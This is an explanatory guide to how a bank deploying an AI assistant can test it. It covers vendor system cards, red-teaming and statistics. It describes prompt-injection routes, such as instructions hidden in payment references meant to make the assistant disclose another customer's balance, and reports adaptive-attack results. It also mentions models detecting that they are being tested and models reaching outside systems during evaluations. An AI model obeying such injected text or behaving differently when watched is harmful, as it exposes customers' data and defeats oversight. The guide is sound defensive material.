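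Anthropic has since relaxed the filters. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. The tests covered three of Anthropic's own products, the Claude chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork, so a bank that calls the model through the API may see a different change. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, an older model answers instead. The bank should therefore record which model gave each answer during its tests, or it may attribute the older model's mistakes to Fable 5.2.

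Some vendors also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find failures. Anthropic includes a live bug bounty among its tests of how well a model resists adaptive attackers. A bounty attracts people with methods that the vendor's staff may not know. But the number of reports also depends on the reward, the rules and who takes part, so a drop in reports does not show that the model has become safer.

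After release, the vendor can learn from real attacks. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its worldwide service, imitates the methods it finds and uses the results to improve its defences. It trains new versions of the browser agent against attacks that currently succeed, and also changes the monitoring and safety instructions around the model. In December 2025 it announced that all Atlas users had received a newly trained version. OpenAI does not expect to ever solve prompt injection completely, and compares it to scams aimed at people.

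A security patch also changes the system the customer tested. A model trained to resist instructions in documents might begin to ignore legitimate ones. For example, the bank's refund policy might include the instruction "ask for the transaction date before raising a request", and the patched model could treat this as an attack. The bank should want the patch, but it should also rerun its ordinary tests when the patch arrives.

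### Reading a system card

Anthropic says in the summary of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) that the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it reports. The model's announcement simply calls it "more resistant" than Opus 5. The bank cannot tell from either statement how often an attack would succeed against its own assistant. To judge that, it needs to know which version Anthropic tested, which safeguards were on, how many attempts the attacker had, which tools the model could use, and who decided whether an attack had worked.

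One system card can contain results from several versions of a model, so the customer needs to check which version each result describes. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1. The bank would normally buy Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells the newer pair in the same way. The stricter safeguards may hardly affect questions about bank fees, but they would matter to a firm whose customers ask about computer security.

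Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. The results may therefore make the model look more vulnerable than it is in Anthropic's own products, but the bank should not assume that it will get the same protection. Most of the prompt-injection tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, also left out production safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Anthropic advises developers who use Haiku 5.5 through the API to add their own safeguards.

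The number of attempts can greatly change an attacker's success rate. Anthropic's card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported results by the kind of agent, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. In one setting without safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. A bank that read only the single-attempt figure would badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

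Test results also depend on the tools the model uses. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and in computer use, where the model operates a screen. The bank's assistant, which reads documents and calls the bank's own tools, resembles neither. In adaptive tests of coding and computer use, Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's more capable models, but it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in graphical computer use. The bank should look for results from the setting closest to its own rather than rely on an average across all settings.

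Finally, the card's reader needs to know who graded the attacks and by what rule. A program can check whether a passport number reached the attacker's address, but someone has to judge whether an agent that began to follow a malicious instruction and then stopped counts as a failure. Two vendors that judge such cases differently could publish different success rates for identical behaviour.

A customer who remembered only that Opus 5.5 was "more resistant" would miss the less favourable results in the rest of the summary. Anthropic cautions that in some cases the model is more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions. In tests where the user openly asked for something malicious, it refused less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work.

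System cards are also difficult to compare across vendors. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 includes prompt-injection scores but does not break them down by agent type or show how they change over repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 describes improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates. The bank cannot rank the three companies from these documents and would need to run the same attacks on each model.

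### Whether the results belong to the served model

Even a detailed system card is useful only if the bank receives the model the card describes. In a scorecard published in August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can check this. They rated nine vendors on 29 core questions, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. The questions cover version names, changelogs, retirement policies, reproducible outputs and support for outside monitoring. They also cover whether a vendor's chatbot uses the same model as its API, and whether its safety evaluations refer to identifiable versions.

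The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek scored 15 each, AI21 scored 12 and Meta scored 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The individual answers are more useful for choosing a vendor than the total, which adds together things of very different value to a customer. For example, a vendor earns one point for a changelog that software can read and one for naming the exact model in a safety evaluation.

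| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| New safety evaluation after major updates | 6 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Exact version named in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9, partly |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
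| Usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
| Terms without restrictions that could prevent benchmarking | 3 of 9 |

Most of the vendors publish substantial safety tests, but Abraham and Bucknall argue that there is no public link between those tests and the model a customer calls. For example, OpenAI's 40-page card for GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. API customers can request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but OpenAI does not state in the card which dated snapshot produced the results.

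Anthropic came closest to reporting results for the model its customers use. It says in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. However, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is sensible for finding out how dangerous a model could be, but it does not show customers how the released version performed.

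Even if the card had given the correct name, the bank could not have confirmed that it was using the system the vendor evaluated, because no vendor gives outsiders a way to check that the weights, system instructions and filters behind an API response match those in the evaluation. The same study found that hosts can also serve the same model differently. A system card is therefore evidence about the model the vendor tested, but the bank needs results from the service it calls before it draws conclusions about that service.

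These findings are somewhat uncertain because one person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether similar evidence was treated alike, but did not independently rescore the vendors. The paper also gives two figures for how many of the nine vendors document changes in the behaviour of individual versions, four in the text and three in the score beside it.

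The zeros are more reliable than most of the other counts, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. But they could see only public evidence, and access to Meta's API was restricted during part of the study. A vendor may keep good internal records or show them to large customers in confidence. A low score shows that outsiders could not find the information, not that the vendor tested badly or misled anyone.

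Independent testing could supply some of the missing evidence, but by Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine vendors have terms that may discourage it. Cohere explicitly restricts benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think this could plausibly cover benchmarking.

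Their example of enforcement is Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to revoke OpenAI's access under a competition clause. Press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a bank that tests its own assistant. The bank is more likely to be affected indirectly, because it will have fewer independent results to compare with the vendor's own if researchers hesitate to publish comparisons. It should still make sure its contract permits its tests.

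### The case for relying on the vendor

The bank would waste much of its effort if it tried to repeat all of the vendor's tests. Few firms could organise 5,000 hours of outside red teaming or train a model to search for attacks. Vendors can also see parts of the system that customers cannot. OpenAI's automated attacker learns from the browser agent's private reasoning, which the company does not show to outside users. Anthropic can switch off its filters to learn whether the model or the filter prevented a failure.

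A vendor also sees attacks on many customers. If someone tries a new method against a retailer, the vendor may be able to protect the bank before the attacker reaches it. The vendor can retrain the model when it finds a weakness, while the bank can only work around the weakness by changing its instructions, adding a filter or removing a tool.

These advantages are greatest for risks that depend mainly on the model. The bank has neither the expertise nor the need to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It can use the vendor's results on general resistance to jailbreaks to choose between models, and focus its own tests on its product.

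The vendor decides what to measure and has a commercial interest in releasing the model. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some of its testers had doubts. A customer should therefore give more weight to results that include failures, absolute numbers and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

### What the vendor cannot test

The vendor does not know the bank's system prompt, and the vendor's own results show that the prompt affects how a model behaves. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its Claude chatbot's system prompt than through the API without a system prompt. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests when Anthropic used a nearly final version of the chatbot's prompt. In longer conversations through the API without a system prompt,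 the model did worse than its predecessor on scenarios about weapons. The bank uses its own prompt, so these results don't describe its assistant.

The vendor's tests also don't include the bank's documents, so a system card can't show whether the assistant finds the current fee schedule or confuses a personal account with a business one. The vendor also doesn't know where an attacker could hide instructions. The assistant reads customers' recent transactions, and a person who sends money can usually include a short reference, so anyone who sends a customer a penny could put text in front of the model. The bank would find this route by tracing who can write each piece of text that the assistant reads.

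The bank wrote the account and refund tools, so only the bank can test what happens when the model uses them wrongly. The vendor may show that its model rarely obeys a malicious email, but not that the account tool refuses another customer's account number or that the refund tool rejects a second request for the same £12 charge. These are partly tests of ordinary software, but they show whether a mistake by the model would do any harm.

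Permissions determine how large that harm can be. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts to obtain a refund and 1% succeed. If the refund tool limits each payment to £20, the bank loses at most £2,000. With a limit of £2,000, it could lose up to £200,000 at the same attack success rate.

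## Designing and running the deploying firm's tests

To cover what the vendor cannot test, the bank should start from the harms the assistant could do. Badagi and colleagues warn that engineers who have no classification of failures test only the ones they happen to think of, and the firm then can't tell which risks it has left uncovered. The work goes in this order:

1. List the harms the assistant could do and who would suffer them.
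2. Trace each route to a harm through the text the model reads and the tools it can call.
3. Write at least one test for each route.
4. Define a pass and a fail before anyone sees a result.
5. Choose the grader, which can be a person, a rule in code or another model.
6. Run the tests against the whole application.
7. Read the failures and a sample of the passes.
8. Add confirmed failures to the regression set.

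### Three tests for the bank

Suppose the bank cut its overdraft fee from £15 to £12 in September, but the old fee schedule is still in the document store. The assistant could quote £15 because the search returned the old schedule, or because the model did not use the new one. To test for this error, the bank leaves both schedules in the store and asks, in a customer's words, what it costs to go overdrawn. The assistant passes if it gives £12 as the current fee. A coded check for "£12" would also accept "£12, or £15 if you have been overdrawn before", so a person or a model has to compare the whole answer with the policy. The bank also records which documents the search returned, so its engineers know whether to repair the search or the prompt.

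The disclosure test puts an attack in a payment reference. The tester invents two customers, Asha and Ben, and gives Ben a balance that appears nowhere else, such as £4,817.36. Asha's account shows a one-penny payment with a reference that instructs the assistant to look up Ben's account. The tester then asks, as Asha, about her recent payments. The assistant fails if Ben's balance appears in its answer, which a short program can check. The program should also record any attempt to open Ben's account, even if the account tool blocked it. A blocked attempt does no harm, but it shows that the model followed the instruction, and the bank would want to know that before giving the model another tool.

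In the refund test, a customer got her £12 back on Monday and angrily asks for it again on Wednesday. The bank's policy allows one refund per charge. The assistant passes only if a simulated payment ledger still shows one refund and the assistant has not promised her another. The bank needs both conditions because the model can promise a refund without requesting it, or request one without mentioning it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, graded attacks in a similar way. In 32 of their 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model scored the agent's final reply on criteria that included whether it hid the action from the user.

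The tests should pass through the same login, filters and prompt as a customer's message. If the bank calls the model directly, it bypasses any code that might stop a mistake, and it may not notice if there is none. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* demonstrates the danger with a small chatbot whose prompt stated each user's role but whose code didn't enforce it. An ordinary user's messages could sometimes get the model to use a document tool reserved for administrators.

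A person also has to check the results. NVISO's automated grader passed 93.33% of the cases, but a manual review found a failure it had missed, and the pass rate fell to 86.66%. Those figures imply only 15 cases, so one grading mistake moved the result by almost seven points. For each failure, the reviewer decides whether the application, the test or the grader was wrong. For example, the expected answer may be out of date if the bank has changed its policy since the test was written. When the reviewer confirms a fault, they add the test case that exposed it to the regression set, along with a few rewordings, because a fix may work only for the original wording.

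### What goes into the test set

Ordinary questions make up most of the set. The bank can take them from real conversations, remove personal details, and have staff write the expected answers and record the policy version each answer relies on. If it samples only by frequency, it may collect hundreds of questions about card delivery and none about closing a dead relative's account. It should also add rare questions where a mistake would do serious harm, and report their results separately.

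Some test cases come in pairs that differ in one attribute, as Facchini's startup pitches did. The bank might send the same refund request from Oliver Shaw and from Amina Yusuf, then compare the decisions and the tool calls. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, a single mismatch may be chance, so the bank has to repeat each pair. Pairs can also reveal sycophancy. The decision should be the same whether a customer asks neutrally if she is due a refund or insists that she is.

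An assistant that refused every request would resist every attack, so the set also needs requests the assistant should grant. The most useful ones closely resemble requests it should refuse. For example, the assistant should show a customer her husband's payments from their joint account, but not those from an account that is his alone. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a similar check in its protocol for testing defences. Testers measure how much useful work the agent does compared with an undefended agent, and how often it asks a person for approval. If it asks too often, staff may start to approve requests without reading them.

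The rest of the set contains attacks, both in customers' messages and in the material the assistant reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute. Attacks in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks in the chat. When the attacker sought a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, a bank that tested only what customers type would probably miss the attacks most likely to succeed.

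### Fixed and hidden tests

A fixed set of tests lets the bank compare September's results with March's, case by case. But people gradually tune the assistant to those tests. An engineer who sees the overdraft test fail might add "the overdraft fee is £12" to the system prompt. The assistant then passes, although the search still returns the old fee schedule and the next fee change will cause the same error. This isn't dishonest, since repairing known failures is part of the engineer's job.

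The bank can check for this with a hidden set of cases that the people tuning the assistant do not see, regularly replacing part of the set with cases from recent conversations and newly published attacks. Suppose the assistant scores 98% on the fixed set and 91% on the hidden one. The engineers may have tuned it to the fixed set, or the hidden cases may be harder. To find out, the bank can test an older version of the assistant on the hidden cases, if the vendor still offers the model that version used. If the older version also scores 91%, the changes since then have probably helped only with cases the engineers knew. Once engineers have read a hidden case to fix a failure, the bank should move it to the fixed set and write a replacement.

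The organisers of public attack tests take similar precautions. Gray Swan selected 4,700 attacks from its 2025 competition and planned to keep a private leaderboard for them, which it would update through later competitions. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran a follow-up competition, promised new scenarios and current models in each round. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

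### Replayed attacks and adaptive attackers

An assistant that resists every saved attack may still fail against an attacker who adapts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They attacked each defence with methods that adapted to it, including reinforcement learning, which OpenAI also used to attack Atlas, and an automated search for better wordings. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

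Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that change the prompt to emphasise the user's real task, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist known attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of attacks. On a selected group of tests, the human participants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

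These rates do not predict how often the bank's assistant would fail. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers ample computing power. When they tested filters, they also let the attacking program see how confident the filter was, which a bank's customer could not see. But the study does show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a defence is resistant. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on a small open model, where adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that did well against fixed attacks.

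Gray Swan's 2025 competition tested agents with simulated tools, a setup closer to the bank's. Between 8 March and 6 April, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. Automated graders judged the attempts, and experts from the British and American AI safety institutes heard appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to produce every kind of forbidden behaviour. The organisers then replayed selected attacks on 19 models, including some that were not in the competition. A single attempt produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and within ten attempts most models had produced nearly all of them.

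In the follow-up that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with the 2025 rates because the scenarios were new and the attacker usually also had to hide the attack from the user. The averages also don't show where the failures occurred. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

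Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A stranger who put text in a payment reference would have neither advantage, but could keep trying for months and would need to succeed only once.

The follow-up also shows the limits of testing with old attacks. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. If the bank collected its attacks on a weak model, a stronger model could resist them all and still be vulnerable to better attacks. Some successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so the bank should replay an attack several times before concluding that a repair has worked.

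For its adaptive tests, the bank should give the attackers the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the refund rules, and let them revise each attack after seeing the response. The attackers should include people who know how refunds work, because they may spot a loophole that a general-purpose program would miss. The bank should also record how many attempts the attackers make.

### What open tools automate

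Automated red-teaming tools usually involve three models. One writes attacks, another is the target, and a third grades the target's responses. The bank supplies a description of its application and a way to reach it.

Microsoft's *PyRIT* can test a complete application over the web or through an automated browser, so the bank's own filters and tools are part of the test. NVIDIA's *garak* is closer to a conventional security scanner and looks for a long list of known weaknesses. *Promptfoo* handles ordinary evaluations as well as attacks, so the bank could keep its fee questions and its attacks in one place.

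| Tool | Backed by | What it automates |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Repeatable scans and adaptive attacks over several turns, with a graphical interface for human testers |
| garak | NVIDIA | Fixed and adaptive probes for weaknesses such as data leakage, prompt injection and jailbreaks |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Evaluations, side-by-side model comparisons, attacks, and checks when developers change code |

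Promptfoo, PyRIT and garak are all open source, but the companies behind them have an interest in the results. OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI and keeps its permissive MIT licence. OpenAI promised to continue the open project and to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. A bank that used Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI and a competitor would therefore depend on a tool that one of the candidates owns. It can inspect the code and stay on one version, but it should write the test cases that decide the choice itself. PyRIT raises a similar concern for Azure customers, since Microsoft (2025) built it into its Foundry service's red-teaming agent. NVIDIA says it will continue to back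 garak, which outside contributors also help maintain.

*Insights and Current Gaps* (2024) compares open-source scanners and recommends choosing one by how easily the firm can customise it, how comprehensive its tests are, and how well it suits the industry. Customisation probably matters most to the bank, because no scanner comes with the bank's refund policy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) is a more recent hands-on assessment that covers agents' misuse of tools.

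### Checking the grader

Code can check the payment ledger, but deciding whether an answer agrees with the bank's policy takes judgement. Staff cannot read thousands of answers after every change, so the bank will probably use a model as the grader. It then has to check how often the grader is right. Two members of staff label the same few hundred answers without seeing the grader's verdicts or each other's, and a third settles their disagreements. The bank compares the grader's verdicts with these labels and separately counts the bad answers that the grader passed and the good answers that it failed. It can later use both error rates to correct its estimate of how often the assistant fails.

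Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe such a check at the American retailer Target, where a model scores product recommendations from 1 to 10. Two experts labelled 498 recommendations and agreed on 85.3% of them. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because 411 of the recommendations were acceptable in the final labels, so a grader that approved everything would have been right 82.5% of the time.

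*Cohen's kappa* allows for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The expected agreement at Target was 71.1%, so the experts' kappa was about 0.49. OpenAI's o3, the grading model, had a kappa of about 0.52 with each expert, so it agreed with them roughly as well as they agreed with each other. If the bank's own staff had a kappa that low, the bank should first write a clearer definition of a pass, since no grader can reliably match labels that people dispute.

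Nesen and colleagues also rewrote the grader's prompt so that the grader would raise fewer alerts and software could read its responses more reliably. They changed the response format and scoring instructions but kept the descriptions of what makes a good recommendation. They measured the effect with *AUC*, the probability that the grader gives a randomly chosen bad recommendation a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

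| Grader | AUC with original prompt | AUC with prompt rewritten for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.871 | 0.829 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.856 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5 | 0.836 | 0.528 |

With the prompt written for o3, GPT-5 did little better than guessing. Even o3 caught only 58% of the bad recommendations, down from 75%. Target uses the new prompt anyway, partly because it causes fewer false alarms in the busiest category and keeps alerts to a number its reviewers can handle. The bank might accept missing more minor wording errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, but not missing more disclosures of customers' data. Its grader would read conversations rather than product titles, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

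A change in the grader can therefore look like a change in the assistant. The bank has to record the grader's exact model name, its prompt, its settings and the score that counts as a failure. It should also keep the assistant's answers. When the vendor retires the grading model, the bank can have the new grader mark both the old answers and the new ones, and compare the scores.

Target calls its grader through a company endpoint, and the model behind it could change without notice. Target's software therefore logs the results of each run, every four hours. For each type of recommendation, it records the run's identifier and time, the grader's identity, the mean and median scores, the share of pairs below the alert threshold, and the number of pairs. It then compares the new run with the previous seven days and issues a warning if the mean score has fallen by at least 1.5 points or the share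 of low scores has risen by at least 15 percentage points. It also compares the past seven days with the past 30 to find slower changes. Nesen and colleagues chose these thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured how quickly they detect a fault or how many false alarms they cause.

The log alone does not show whether the grader or the recommendations changed. Nesen and colleagues intend the log to complement a fixed calibration set, which the grader rescores periodically. The bank could keep 200 old answers with their human labels as this set. Those answers never change, so if the grader's verdicts on them shift by more than its usual variation, the grader has changed.

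An attacker may also fool the grader, because the answer it grades can contain the attacker's text. Nasr and colleagues warn of this weakness and checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring. The bank should also check by hand any result that would decide whether a change goes live.

### Running the tests safely

An attack test tries to make the assistant do harm, so the bank has to make sure a successful attack harms nobody. The bank should use invented customers and accounts, because attacks sent to a hosted model leave its network. The refund tool should write to a simulated ledger and have no credentials for the real payment system. Apart from the connection to the model, the test environment should have no internet access.

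Even experienced testers can fail to isolate a test environment. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A written rule requiring isolation is therefore not enough. Before each run, someone at the bank should try to reach an outside website and a production database from inside the environment, and the run should start only if both attempts fail. During the run, someone should watch the outgoing connections and be able to stop the whole run immediately.

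The bank should also tell its vendor or host about large attack tests in advance. Otherwise the host's misuse checks may flag thousands of attempted jailbreaks as a real attack. If the host then suspended the account, customers could also lose access to the assistant.

A safe test environment still has to resemble the real one. The bank can copy the live prompt, documents, filters and refund limits, and replace only the last step, which moves the money. If it also simplifies the refund rules, it is no longer testing the rules that protect its money.

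### Whether passing tests gives false confidence

A bank with a long record of passed tests may relax its other precautions, which would leave it worse off if the tests were poor. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that many defences in image recognition seemed robust against fixed attacks but failed once attackers adapted. A later study broke thirteen more whose designers had already used adaptive attacks in their own tests. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken but can never prove that it is robust. The bank should therefore report each pass together with the attempts behind it, what the attackers knew, and which routes remain untested. For example, it could report "no disclosures in 2,000 adaptive attempts through payment references", which a manager can judge, rather than "the assistant is secure".

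The model may also detect that it is in a test and behave differently. The tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 showed that some recent models mention in their output that they may be in a test. Such a remark does not prove that the model changed its behaviour, and a model that makes no remark may still have detected the test. This risk is a good reason to avoid obviously unrealistic details, such as a customer called Test User with a balance of exactly £1,000 and an account opened that morning.

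The bank can test whether such signs matter by running the same case twice, once with Test User and once with a realistic customer, and repeating the pair many times. If the assistant is more careful with Test User, the older results probably make it look safer than it is. The bank can also compare tests with live traffic. If the assistant requests a refund in 6% of test conversations about fees but in 9% of live ones, the live customers may have had better claims, but someone should read a sample of both to find out.

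Neither comparison can rule out that the model detects something the testers have missed. The bank should therefore rely most on protections that work however the model behaves. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements with more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive program. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was application code that checked each response before it reached the user, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The bank should expect somewhat less from such a check, because code can recognise an account number far more easily than a description of someone's debts. A refund limit in code is simpler, and the bank can test it without the model by sending oversized requests straight to the refund tool.

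## Telling a real change from chance

In March, the bank's assistant answered 480 of 500 test questions correctly. Suppose the bank reruns the same questions in September and gets 470 correct answers. The assistant may have become worse, or the drop may be due to chance. To tell which, the bank needs to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed.

### Why the same question gets different answers

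The serving software picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

Language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an open model, Qwen3-235B, gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

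The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a program starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts before adding, it gets 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The bank's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, although no information passes between customers. The effect is tiny, but it can change which token ranks as most probable when two are almost tied.

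When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to run in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the change and 26 without it, which may explain why hosts don't make it standard. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of this variation in answers in SGLang, a widely used serving program.

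The hardware a model runs on can also change its scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. That set has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by more than three points. On a larger set, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Models that did not reason at length varied less, and using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation. But a customer of a hosted model cannot choose the chips or the number format.

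Some APIs let the customer fix a *seed*, which makes the software repeat the same random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not rounding.

The bank should test the assistant at the temperature the product uses and measure the variation in the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against testing at temperature zero just to get steadier results, unless the product also runs at temperature zero. Suppose the assistant answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time at its normal setting. At temperature zero it would almost always give the more probable answer, which is the correct one, so the test would show close to 100% while three customers in ten still got the wrong answer.

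### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the bank makes 300 attempts to extract another customer's data, and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so with a true rate of 1% or more, all 300 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. The exact 95% upper bound on *p* is 0.99%, the rate at which the probability of 300 failures is 5%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound, giving 3/300 = 1%.

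Therefore, 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of, say, 0.5%. If the error occurs in ordinary conversations, that rate would mean about 50 failures a day at the bank. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Small success rates also matter because attackers can try many times. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Yet at that rate, the bank's test of 300 attempts would produce no successes 55% of the time.

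These figures are correct only if attempts are independent, which is rarely quite true of attacks. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% after about eight. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts on the hard ones gained little. An attacker who learns from each response, though, may do better than the formula predicts. The bank should use the formula for a rough estimate and then test long sequences of attempts directly.

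### Variants of one prompt

Test authors often produce a large set by rewording a small one. If the bank's 300 attempts were 30 attacks with ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of an attack succeeded or failed together, the bank would have only 30 independent results. The upper bound would then be 9.5% instead of 1%.

The truth is usually between these extremes. Statisticians describe it with a *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance (the square of the standard deviation). For groups of equal size *m*, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten wordings per group and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 300 attempts provide about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 3.7%. The bank can't estimate *r* from a run with no failures, so it has to use earlier tests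 in which some attacks succeeded.

Grouping related results can greatly increase the *standard error*, which measures how much an average would vary from one sample to another. For a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he grouped questions about the same passage. Grouping can also change a conclusion. In Facchini's startup study, the fall in the elite premium was no longer statistically significant once each founder name counted as one observation.

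To account for grouping, the bank can use a *bootstrap*. A program draws whole groups at random from the results, allowing repeats, until it has as many groups as the original test. It calculates the failure rate, repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as a *confidence interval*, a range of plausible values for the true rate. Cases should be grouped together if they share something, such as the original attack, the policy document or the invented customer. If the bank asks each question five times, those five answers also form a group. A bootstrap doesn't work when there are no failures, because every redrawn sample has none either. In that case, the bank should divide three by the number of groups to get a cautious upper bound on the failure rate.

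### How many trials a comparison needs

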